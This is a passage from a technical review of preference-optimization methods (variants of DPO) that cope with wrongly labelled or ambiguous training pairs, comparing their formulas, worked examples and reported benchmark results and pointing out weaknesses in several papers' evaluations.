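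| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

Both baselines beat DPO-PRO on this measure at 30% noise, although the paper says DPO-PRO did best at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO trailed both baselines at 0% and 30% and led only at 60%.

Flipping 60% of the labels reverses every preference, so a label of 0.9 becomes 0.42, and all the new labels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. At ρ = 0.1, the best gap for each of them is zero. DPO-PRO probably did better at 60% because it learned less from labels that pointed the wrong way, which makes its lead there less impressive than it looks.

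The comparison with Dr. DPO is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues' appendix gives the Dr. DPO loss with the opposite sign from Wu and colleagues' version, and this change would raise the weight of high-loss pairs. If Kim and colleagues' code follows the appendix, the baseline they tested is closer to KLDPO.

They also trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in India. These functions determine who receives a limited number of phone calls from health workers. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that goals in this field are often subjective and data sets small. An AI judge compared each pair of functions ten times to produce a soft label. Without added noise, the functions written by the DPO model won 55.0% of comparisons with functions from the training data, and those from DPO-PRO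 won 35.3%. With 30% simulated flips, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. A robust method should lose less than others when labels get worse, but worse labels shouldn't raise its win rate by 29 points, so the test may be too noisy to rank the methods.

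## Estimating which labels are wrong during training

Other methods estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and act on that estimate, rather than applying a fixed rule to every high-loss pair. Most of the evidence comes from the language model being trained. If training on thousands of pairs has made the model favour accurate answers, the implicit reward gap *h* will probably be negative on a pair whose label favours a false one.

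### ROPO's cautious weight and filter

*ROPO* combines a new loss with repeated filtering of the data. The gradient weight of its loss is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-h)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(h)\big)$$

With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, ROPO's weight is 1.00 at *h* = 0, 0.39 at *h* = −3 and 0.26 at *h* = −6. Standard DPO's weight rises across the same three points, from 0.50 to 0.95 to 0.998. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts most, whereas ROPO favors pairs where the model prefers neither response.

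ROPO's loss combines the DPO loss with σ(−*h*), the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer. When each pair has many labels, minimizing σ(−*h*) alone gives the majority answer a probability of 1. Random flips don't change which answer has the majority, so this term tolerates noise, but it also turns a 60–40 preference into certainty. ROPO's developers keep a small amount of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities might prevent discrimination against minorities.

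Between rounds of training, ROPO ranks all the pairs by loss and drops the 20% with the highest loss. On Reddit summaries with some labels flipped, about 60% of the pairs it dropped had flipped labels, compared with 34% when DPO was used for both training and filtering. For any one model, the two losses would select the same pairs, because both fall as *h* rises. The better filtering must therefore come from training with ROPO, which produces a model that fits the wrong labels less closely.

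Filtering can also remove important prompts, such as one meant to reduce occupational bias, because their answers are labeled wrongly. The developers therefore sample new answers to each discarded prompt, pair them with the two original answers and mark the new ones as rejected. They add back the pair with the lowest loss, meaning the one whose label the model already agrees with most.

They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

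| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| New loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| New loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

In these results, the new loss accounts for more of the gain on noisy data than filtering does, although the developers call filtering the most effective part. Without added flips, the loss slightly reduced the win rate. ROPO's lead was larger on Reddit summaries. At a 40% flip rate, Mistral won 76% of comparisons with human-written summaries when trained with ROPO and 50% when trained with DPO. With longer training at a 20% flip rate, ROPO's win rate on the summaries rose from 69% after the first pass over the data to 78% after the third, while DPO's fell from 57% to 49%.

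### RE-PO and the reliability of annotators

ROPO drops the same share of pairs whatever the quality of the data. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the share of wrong labels instead, separately for each annotator where the data identify them. They assume that every pair has one correct preference and that an annotator records it with probability η, the annotator's reliability. This is the exact flip model with a flip rate of 1 − η, so the probability of the recorded label is

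$$\eta\,\sigma(h) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-h)$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is the first term divided by the sum, which simplifies to

$$w = \sigma\!\left(h + \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

At η = 0.9 the logarithm is 2.2, so *w* is 0.9 for a label that the model neither supports nor contradicts and falls below one half when the model contradicts the label by more than 2.2.

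The method is a form of expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating something hidden and updating the model with the estimate. For each batch, training does the following:

1. It computes *w* for every pair from the current model and reliabilities.
2. It updates the language model with the soft-label loss, using *w* as the target.
3. It moves each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average *w* of that annotator's labels in the batch.

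An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 whose labels average 0.6 in one batch drops to 0.87.

The gradient weight is *w* − σ(*h*), as in the exact flip model, so RE-PO's new element is the learned reliability, η. When η is above one half, *w* is larger than σ(*h*), so the update on a suspect label becomes very small but keeps its sign. The paper describes the update as reversing direction when *w* is close to 0, but this happens only for annotators whose estimated reliability is below one half.

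Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one if the model's preferences are already perfectly calibrated. This condition is demanding, because a model that met it wouldn't need the labels. They checked the result with a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth and flipping some at random. The estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities, including when one of two simulated annotators got steadily worse.

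The main tests used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their data didn't identify annotators, so RE-PO used one reliability for all the labels. It raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. It also improved three other preference losses, although label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight comparisons. With MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, RE-PO used a separate reliability for each. It beat DPO by 3.0 and 4.4 points, and by nearly as much with a different judge.

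The 7-point gain for Mistral depended on a starting reliability of 0.9. With values of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the win rate was about 31%, a gain of 2 to 3 points.

Some of the labels with the lowest *w* were plainly wrong. In one pair, the prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The chosen answer gave the right number and then invented more questions and answers, some of them wrong. The rejected answer gave the same number with a one-line explanation. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct.

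### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

RE-PO has to treat every label as either right or wrong, which doesn't suit two equally good answers. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility. Their method divides each pair among three states: *clean* (the label is right), *flip* (the opposite label is right) and *tie* (neither answer should gain much). It works as follows:

1. Training keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the gaps and computes *z*, the number of standard deviations by which a pair's *h* lies above the mean.
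2. Each state has a starting weight. Training multiplies the clean weight by $e^{z/0.55}$, the flip weight by $e^{-z/0.55}$ and the tie weight by $e^{-|z|/1.15}$, then rescales the three results to sum to 1. These are the state shares.
3. The corrected loss averages three losses according to those shares. They are −log σ(*h*) for clean, −log σ(−*h*) for flip and log(1 + $e^{|h|}$) for tie.
4. The final loss mixes the corrected loss with the standard DPO loss. The corrected part grows with the largest share and can't exceed 85%. It is zero for the first 7% of training, when the gaps carry little information.

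Training treats the shares as constants at each step, so the model can't lower its loss simply by moving a pair to another state. The method needs no second model and adds almost no computation.

To compare it with RE-PO, suppose the model agrees with three labels in a batch of four pairs (*h* = 0.5) and disagrees with the fourth (*h* = −0.5). With η = 0.9, RE-PO estimates that the fourth label is correct with probability σ(−0.5 + 2.2) = 0.85. The gradient weight for that pair is 0.85 − 0.38 = 0.47, compared with 0.62 under standard DPO.

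For PLC-DPO, suppose the running mean and standard deviation match this batch, at 0.25 and 0.43. The fourth pair then has *z* = −1.73. The paper doesn't give the starting weights, so suppose they are 0.8 for clean and 0.1 each for flip and tie. The shares are then 0.01 for clean, 0.98 for flip and 0.01 for tie. The corrected loss has a gradient weight of −0.35 and makes up 83% of the total. The DPO loss, with a weight of 0.62, makes up the other 17%. The combined weight is 0.83 × (−0.35) + 0.17 × 0.62 = −0.18, so PLC-DPO pushes the model towards the answer marked as rejected.

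The outcome changes if all four gaps are four times as large:

| Gradient weight of the fourth pair | *h* = −0.5 | *h* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| RE-PO | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| PLC-DPO | −0.18 | 0.07 |

*z* is the same in both columns, so the three shares don't change. PLC-DPO always keeps some of the DPO loss, so even a pair whose flip share is 1 is trained as if it had a soft label of 0.15, and its loss is lowest at a gap of −1.73. PLC-DPO therefore trains on the reversed label until the gap reaches about −1.73, after which the pair has little effect on training.

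PLC-DPO measures gaps from the running mean, so it can reverse a label that matches the model's ranking merely because the gap is smaller than most others. For example, suppose the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A pair with *h* = 0.2 has a label that matches the model's ranking, but its *z* is −1.6 and, with the same starting weights, its flip share is 0.96.

The tie state also pushes the gap towards zero harder than a soft label of 0.5 would. Its loss always equals the larger of the clean and flip losses, so the push has a weight of at least 0.5, however small the gap is. With a soft label of 0.5, the push weakens as the gap closes.

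### Predicting flips from the pair itself

Besides the model's gap, features of the answers can be evidence that a label is wrong. People may make more mistakes on long or hard-to-read answers, so *When Human Preferences Flip* gives each pair its own flip probability ε. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts ε by logistic regression from the answers' length, perplexity (how unlikely the text is under the model) and implicit reward. For each feature, it uses the average of the two answers' values and the absolute difference between them.

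FA-DPO uses the predicted ε in the exact flip loss. At *h* = 0 the gradient weight is 0.5 − ε, so it is 0.3 for a pair with ε = 0.2, zero for ε = 0.5 and −0.3 for ε = 0.8. FA-DPO can therefore reverse a label, as PLC-DPO can. Training starts with a warm-up that fits the flip predictor using what the language model has learned so far, then alternates between updating the two models. In one test, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

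Swapping the two answers doesn't change any of the features, so the predictor can learn that labels are unreliable when the answers differ greatly in length, but not that annotators wrongly favour the longer one. Any information about which answer is wrongly favoured has to come from the language model.

To test the method, the researchers built a random flip predictor from the same kinds of feature and reversed every label whose predicted flip probability exceeded 0.8. They gave FA-DPO only the length features, so that it couldn't match the true pattern exactly. *When Human Preferences Flip* reports that, with 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, Llama 3.1 8B reached 78.9% accuracy on clean pairs when trained with FA-DPO, compared with 65.0% with DPO. GPT-4o preferred the FA-DPO model's answers to the starting model's 68.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the DPO model's answers.

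The added flips are the kind of error FA-DPO is designed to handle, much as random flips are for rDPO. Without added flips, a smaller model had almost the same win rate under FA-DPO (66.9%) as under DPO (67.0%). Either the original labels contain few mistakes of this kind, or correcting them doesn't improve the model's answers.

### Learning the weights by two-level optimization

Qu and colleagues use a small neural network to compute each pair's weight from *h* and the sum of the two answers' implicit rewards. In principle, suitable weights can fully correct for random flips. If 90% of people prefer the first answer and 20% of labels are flipped at random, 74% of the recorded labels favour the first answer. The flips reduce the odds in its favour from 9 to 2.85, and giving labels for the first answer 3.2 times the weight of labels for the second restores the original odds.

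Nobody knows these ratios in practice, so the network learns them through two linked optimizations. The inner one takes a trial step of weighted DPO. The outer one asks whether the resulting language model does better on a separate objective, and adjusts the weighting network accordingly. Pair *i* gains weight if

$$c_i = d \cdot \nabla L_i$$

is positive, where *d* is the gradient of the outer objective and $L_i$ is the pair's DPO loss. A positive value means that training on the pair also improves the outer objective. Computing a separate gradient for every pair would be expensive. The researchers instead move the model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along *d* and measure how much each pair's loss changes.

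Earlier methods of this type usually needed a set of trusted labels for the outer objective. The new method, PACMR-DPO, paraphrases each prompt by translating it into Chinese and back. The model should prefer the same answer for the paraphrase as for the original prompt. The method counts only pairs where the model's original preference had a probability of at least 0.6.

GPT-5.1 compared the results with standard DPO's on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues:

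| Data | Labels flipped | Wins over DPO, paraphrases | Wins over DPO, trusted labels | Mean weight, correct / flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 61.6% | 52.8% | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Summaries | 40% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 0.56 / 0.41 |
| Dialogue | 20% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 0.54 / 0.39 |
| Dialogue | 40% | 40.6% | 39.0% | 0.52 / 0.50 |

Many comparisons were ties, so a win rate of 40.6% still means more wins than losses. Paraphrases did about as well as trusted labels, or better. But on dialogues with 40% of labels flipped, the network could hardly separate wrong labels from correct ones. Using σ(*h*) as the weight did almost as well as the learned weights in several settings. At a 30% flip rate, it won 61.5% of the summary comparisons, compared with 61.1% for the learned weights, so learning the weights doesn't always help.

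### PLC-DPO's results

Cho and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods, with 57 combinations of training data, model and benchmark. They used the same settings throughout and measured how often a separate reward model preferred each method's answers to those of DPO trained on the same data. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, and the next best method, which they call rDPO, averaged 55.5%. The averages hide large differences between data sets:

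| Training data | Combinations | rDPO | ROPO | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 45.4% | 59.6% | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 78.9% | 39.0% | 50.4% | 74.3% |
| Nectar | 14 | 49.2% | 34.6% | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 48.1% | 48.9% | 48.8% | 50.2% |

PLC-DPO outperforms DPO on UltraFeedback and HH-Golden, a dialogue dataset, and is level with it on the other two datasets, which are fairly clean. Its lead over ROPO on UltraFeedback is small. In repeated training runs with three random seeds, PLC-DPO was slightly ahead of ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly behind on UltraFeedback's own prompts. ROPO did much worse than DPO on Nectar and HH-Golden, perhaps because it discards a fifth of the pairs even when few labels are wrong.

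The second-place result, 55.5%, may not be for robust DPO, because the paper's list of baselines cites a length-regularized version of DPO for "rDPO" instead of the method by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as an alternative judge, preferred PLC-DPO's answers to DPO's on 56.8% of 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 61.3% of 80 Vicuna prompts. On the full benchmarks, the reward model preferred PLC-DPO's answers 61.4% and 76.9% of the time. Both judges favored PLC-DPO, but its advantage is probably smaller than the reward model's results suggest.

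Randomly flipping labels increased PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO. On Nectar, the two were level without added flips, but PLC-DPO won 72.3% of comparisons when both were trained with 30% of labels flipped. On ORPO-mix, it won 69.5%. ROPO did almost as well, winning 69.3% on Nectar and 68.7% on ORPO-mix, while RE-PO and Dr. DPO won between 49% and 56%.

To test ties, the researchers replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, and randomly marked one answer in each as chosen. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%, and RE-PO's from 46.8% to 51.6%. The tie state may explain little of PLC-DPO's gain. When the researchers scored the 30% set with a model trained on the original data, the average tie share was 0.094 on the new ties and 0.084 on the other pairs. The flip share differed more, at 0.194 on the new ties and 0.127 on the other pairs.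 This makes sense because a random label on a tie often contradicts the model's slight preference. In a separate test, removing the tie state lowered the average win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 7.4 points for removing the flip state.

Human disagreement had a similarly small effect. On MultiPref, the average tie share was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs that divided annotators and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. These differences are statistically clear and in the expected order, but they are so small that PLC-DPO treats pairs that divided annotators almost exactly like unanimous ones.

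### Why RE-PO did worse as a baseline

RE-PO beat DPO by 3 to 7 points in the main tests in its own paper, but in Cho and colleagues' comparison it won an average of 49.2% of comparisons with DPO, slightly worse than no correction. The base models alone can't explain the difference, because both papers used versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On UltraFeedback, RE-PO won about 49% of comparisons with DPO for Mistral and 51% for Llama.

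Other parts of the setup differ. Cao and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models that could already judge answers well, trained them on answers sampled from those models, and measured length-adjusted wins against a common set of reference answers. Cho and colleagues started from models that had only learned to imitate example conversations, trained them on a fixed set of answers, and used a reward model to judge each model directly against DPO. RE-PO is also sensitive to its starting reliability, so an untuned RE-PO baseline could lose much of the benefit.

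The size of the gaps may matter most. Cho and colleagues use a common β of 0.01, which keeps *h* small. At *h* = 0.1 and *h* = −0.1, RE-PO's gradient weights are 0.38 and 0.42, almost exactly four fifths of DPO's. Adam-type optimizers largely cancel this constant factor, so RE-PO becomes nearly the same as DPO. The estimated reliability also hardly changes, because *w* stays close to η. PLC-DPO avoids the problem by dividing the gaps by their standard deviation, so small gaps can still produce strong corrections. Retraining RE-PO with a larger β would test this explanation.

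### Self-confirmation

All these methods rely on the model to some extent to judge its own training data. A model with a mistaken preference may overrule the labels that would have corrected it, become more confident and overrule more of them. Suppose that the batch of four pairs follows the earlier example of a model that prefers longer answers, in which only the fourth pair separates accuracy from length. Its label correctly favours the shorter, more accurate answer, and the model has yet to learn from it. The total push on each preference is:

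| Method | Push towards accuracy | Push towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1.76 | 0.51 |
| RE-PO | 1.41 | 0.48 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.85 | 1.22 |

Under DPO and RE-PO, the preference for accuracy grows faster than the preference for length. PLC-DPO reverses the fourth label, so the mistaken preference for length grows faster instead. If the fourth label had wrongly favoured an inaccurate answer, PLC-DPO would have done best, with a push towards accuracy of 1.22 compared with DPO's 0.51.

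Cho and colleagues acknowledge that early mistakes could persist, and they report several checks. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flip share was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. When one flipped and one unflipped pair were drawn at random, the flipped pair had the higher flip share 73% of the time. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training did not change that figure, which suggests that early mistakes don't persist. The first fifth of training also accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction.

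These are reassuring results for random flips, which don't teach the model a consistent wrong preference. Another test in the same paper, with flips on what the researchers call hard pairs, went much worse:

| Hard-pair flips | Flip share, flipped pairs | Flip share, other pairs | Flipped pair ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 49% |
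| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 59% |

Chance would be 50%, so at the lower rates PLC-DPO treated the untouched labels as more suspect than the reversed ones. The researchers note that the untouched labels include natural mistakes and that the flip share isn't meant to be an audit. These caveats could explain a weak signal, but they are unlikely to explain one in the wrong direction.

They also compared the flip shares with the judgements of a separate reward model on 8,000 clean pairs. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and a pair it disagreed with had a higher flip share than a pair it agreed with 78% of the time. This evidence comes from outside the language model, but the reward model is also the judge in the paper's main results. If the two models share a bias, such as one toward longer answers, that bias would raise both their agreement and the win rates.

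*When Human Preferences Flip* tests ROPO on harder, feature-dependent flips, where all the reversed labels follow a pattern that a model can learn. On UltraFeedback with a 1-billion-parameter model, ROPO's accuracy fell from 70.8% without flips to 54.1% with 40% of labels reversed, slightly above DPO's 51.9%. ROPO had performed well with random flips at the same rate. Once a model has learned a systematic error, it no longer gives a high loss to the labels that contain it.

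The other replies are only partial. Cao and colleagues say that RE-PO could fail if the starting model were badly misaligned, but that they saw no such failure with strong instruction-tuned models. Qu and colleagues use paraphrases to test whether the model is consistent, but a model that prefers longer answers will still prefer them after the prompt has been translated into Chinese and back. Trusted labels are a stronger safeguard because they can contradict the model's judgments.

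Minority views are a particular problem because a model that has learned the majority's taste can't distinguish them from mistakes. On MultiPref, RE-PO gave most annotators a reliability near 1 and gave much lower values to a smaller group, which Cao and colleagues describe as noisy. Some of that group may have been careless, but Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement in the same data to taste and ambiguous prompts. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers would also get a low reliability estimate, and if it fell below one half, RE-PO would start training the model towards the opposite of that person's choices. Asking low-reliability annotators to label some pairs again would help separate careless people from those with unusual tastes, because careless people are more likely to contradict themselves.

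## Weighting tokens and passages within an answer

Even a correct label applies to text that didn't affect the annotator's choice. Suppose someone asks how to store cooked rice. The chosen answer is "Keep the rice in the fridge, cover it and eat it within a day", and the rejected one is "Keep the rice on the counter, cover it and eat it within a day". Only one phrase differs, but standard DPO penalizes every word of the rejected answer, including the good advice to cover the rice.

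### Where token weights enter

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so *h* is also a sum:

$$h = \beta\Big[\sum_t a_t\,\delta_t^{\,c} - \sum_t b_t\,\delta_t^{\,r}\Big], \qquad \delta_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The superscripts mark the chosen and rejected answers, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the token weights, which standard DPO sets to 1. Each token's gradient is scaled by the pair's gradient weight, 1 − σ(*h*), times the token's weight.

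Suppose training has changed the log-probabilities in the rice example as follows, with β = 0.1. The last two columns compare equal weights with rejected-token weights of 0.7 for the wrong phrase and 0.3 elsewhere:

| Passage | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Push down, equal weights | Push down, token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the rice" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| "in the fridge" / "on the counter" | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
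| "cover it and eat it within a day" | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

With equal weights, the upward and downward pushes on the shared opening cancel exactly, because its tokens follow the same text in both answers. The closing advice follows different text in each answer, so its pushes cancel only in part. Token weights reduce the penalty on that advice, but they also leave a net upward push on the opening, because tokens in the chosen answer still have a weight of 1.

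### GAW-PO: would the penalty interfere?

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, set the weight of each rejected token by estimating whether penalizing it would interfere with learning the chosen answer. Their method, released in October 2026, works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient that would make the chosen answer more likely, and averages these gradients over the whole data set to get a second, more general direction.
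2. For each rejected token, it computes the gradient that would make that token more likely, takes the dot product with each of the two directions and keeps the larger result, $s_t$.
3. It divides $s_t$ by the largest absolute score in the same answer and converts the result to a weight:

$$b_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_u |s_u|}\right)$$

A token with a positive score moves the model's parameters in a similar direction to the chosen answer, so it gets a smaller penalty. Weights always fall between 0.27 and 0.73, and an unrelated token gets 0.5. GAW-PO therefore roughly halves the penalty on the rejected answer, with the weights on individual tokens differing by a factor of at most 2.7.

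The weights depend on context. One rejected answer opened with a code-block marker although the prompt had asked for only the data, and the marker got a high weight. The same marker got a low weight in an answer to a prompt without that instruction.

The researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks covering maths, reasoning, code and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for the next best method, TIS-DPO, which takes token weights from two contrasting models. GAW-PO did best on eight benchmarks, but two of them, BBH (reasoning) and LiveCodeBench (programming), account for almost three quarters of its average gain over DPO. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 29.8%, below the starting model's 31.5%.

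The 0.97-point gain may come entirely from the learning rate, which was five times as high for GAW-PO as for DPO. In a separate test, the researchers gave both methods the higher rate and varied β from 0.2 to 0.002. The two performed similarly at the higher values. DPO did best at about β = 0.02, then deteriorated sharply and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell, and its best average, 47.82 at β = 0.002, was higher than DPO's best at any β.

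This result is more impressive than the main reported gain. At β = 0.002, the difference between the two answers' log-probability ratios must reach 500 before *h* reaches 1, so training can push the model very far from its reference.

### PORT: token weights for noisy labels

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use token weights to limit the damage from wrong labels. Their analysis suggests that a token should count less when its label is likely to be wrong and its gradient is large. Flip probabilities are unknown and separate gradients are expensive, so PORT, released in November 2026, uses the probabilities that the model already computes:

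$$w_t = \gamma\, \exp\!\big(-\rho\,(F_t^{\,r} - F_t^{\,c})\big)$$

$F_t$ is the token's percentile rank, as a fraction, among all the token probabilities in the batch. The same weight applies to the chosen and rejected tokens at position *t*. With the published settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weight is 1.74 when the chosen token is at the 80th percentile and the rejected token is at the 30th, and 1.29 when the ranks are swapped.

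The percentile gap is a rough substitute for the ideal quantity. Over 8,752 tokens, it had a correlation of 0.45 with the gradient size multiplied by the simulated flip probability, so it explains about a fifth of the variation in that product. PORT also compares tokens by position, so one extra word near the start of an answer misaligns all later comparisons.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with 30% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred the PORT-trained model's answers to the starting model's in 67.6% of decided comparisons, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, which selects pairs during training. On Qwen3 4B, PORT and SamS were about equal, at 53.6% and 53.8%, and DPO reached 46.3%.

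They also trained models on Anthropic's Harmless dialogues and used a safety classifier to judge one answer to each of 100 prompts:

| Labels flipped | Safe answers, DPO | Safe answers, best other method | Safe answers, PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 54% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 53% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 48% | 53% |

With 100 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so PORT's lead over the next best method could be chance. Its lead of 11 to 15 points over DPO is more convincing. Answers classified as safe weren't necessarily good. For example, when a prompt asked how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in, the PORT model rambled about Mother's Day and ice cream, and the classifier counted this as safe.

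### AAO: discounting shared words

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, argue that words common to both answers confuse training because DPO pushes their probabilities up and down at once. Their method, AAO, compares the embedding of each token (the vector that represents it at the model's input) with those of all the tokens in the other answer. The highest similarity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes the token's score *S*. Two thresholds, *a* and *b*, then determine its weight:

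| Score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Above *a* ("ambiguous") | (1 − *S*)² |
| Between *b* and *a* | 1 |
| Below *b* ("key") | 1 + *S* |

A small network learns the thresholds during training. The rescaling formula as printed would give every token a score of 1, so the code presumably rescales over the whole pair. Oddly, a key token with no resemblance to the other answer gets a weight of 1, which is lower than the weight for a key token that resembles it slightly.

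Input embeddings also do not depend on context. If one answer is "take the tablets before meals, not after" and the other is "take the tablets after meals, not before", every word appears in both. AAO would give them all a weight near zero, even though swapping two words reverses the advice. GAW-PO can distinguish these cases because its gradients depend on the preceding text.

AAO did better than DPO on all the reported measures for two model families. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

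| Starting model | Measure | DPO | Random weights | AAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 22.5% | 19.1% | 28.4% |
| Base | Arena-Hard | 26.0% | 25.4% | 41.0% |
| Base | Harmless answers | 83.1% | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Instruction-tuned | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 45.9% | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Instruction-tuned | Arena-Hard | 29.6% | 27.9% | 42.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | Harmless answers | 96.1% | 97.3% | 98.4% |

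Random weights didn't produce these gains, but the token weights may not explain all of them. AAO also adds two other losses, one of which directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, and removing the added losses weakened the results. Standard DPO with the same chosen-answer loss would have been a fairer baseline.

### Alignment-Weighted DPO: reasoning and final answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning and the answer can differ in safety. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a model trained to reason about safety still produced harmful content. In about 15% of these cases, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or flawed reasoning led to a safe one.

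They sample several responses to each prompt and have a judge model score the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the whole response. Two responses form a pair if their overall scores differ by more than a threshold. The loss is

$$L = w_{\mathrm{reason}}\,L_{\mathrm{reason}} + w_{\mathrm{answer}}\,L_{\mathrm{answer}}$$

where each part has its own DPO loss, and the weights are proportional to the differences in harm scores. If the reasoning scores differ by 1 point and the answer scores by 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Separate losses also prevent a large gap in the reasoning from hiding a failure to fix the answer, which can happen when one *h* covers both.

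The formula causes a problem when the chosen response has the safer answer but the more harmful reasoning. For example, differences of −4 for the answer and 1 for the reasoning give weights of 1.33 and −0.33. The negative weight correctly reverses the preference for the reasoning, but it also leaves that part of the loss with no lower bound, the same weakness as in rDPO.

The tests used 20 kinds of jailbreak, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and MMLU, a set of exam questions:

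| Model | Harmful responses, before | Harmful responses, DPO | Harmful responses, weighted | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% | 41.5% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 41.5% | 54.7% |

"Before" means after safety training with written reasoning, which had already produced much of the reduction in harmful responses. On Llama 2 7B, safety training without the reasoning left a harmful response rate of 26.0%.

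According to the paper's description of its baselines, DPO started from the model without reasoning and used different preference pairs, so the DPO columns aren't a clean comparison. DPO's MMLU average and spread are also identical for Llama 2 and Mistral, which suggests a copying error. Hu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same data for Llama 3.1 8B, and the weighted version did better on both safety and MMLU. This is the best evidence for the passage weights, but it covers only one model.

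### What the weights cost

Token weights can also come from the model's attention, the internal scores that determine how much each token draws on the others. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the starting model to choose the better of two answers with a single token, and measure how much that token attends to each token in the answers. Their method, AttentionPO, repeats this with the answers in the opposite order and rescales the weights to average 1 within each answer.

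| Method | Weights | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 0.27–0.73 on rejected tokens, 1 on chosen tokens | 63 GPU-hours per data set |
| PORT | 1.11–2.02 | No extra passes through the model |
| AAO | From 0 to below 2 | 0.4% more training time |
| AttentionPO | Average of 1 | Two forward passes per pair |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | Two passage weights that sum to 1 | Several sampled responses per prompt, each scored by a judge |

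GAW-PO takes a lot of compute for a single run, since training alone took about 40 GPU-hours. The researchers save much more compute than that by calculating gradients only for a small adapter attached to the model, and by obtaining the dot products for all the tokens in an answer together, without storing each token's gradient. Developers can reuse the weights in later runs, but the weights reflect the starting model and don't change as it learns.

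Hu and colleagues also trained three other models on the pairs they had built with Llama 2 7B. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the harmful response rate from 0.8% to 1.7%, still well below the 5.4% before preference training.

### Better credit or a weaker penalty?

A method that reduces the penalty on rejected answers could help without identifying the right tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this at β = 0.002 with two controls. One gave every rejected token GAW-PO's average weight, 0.489, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1:

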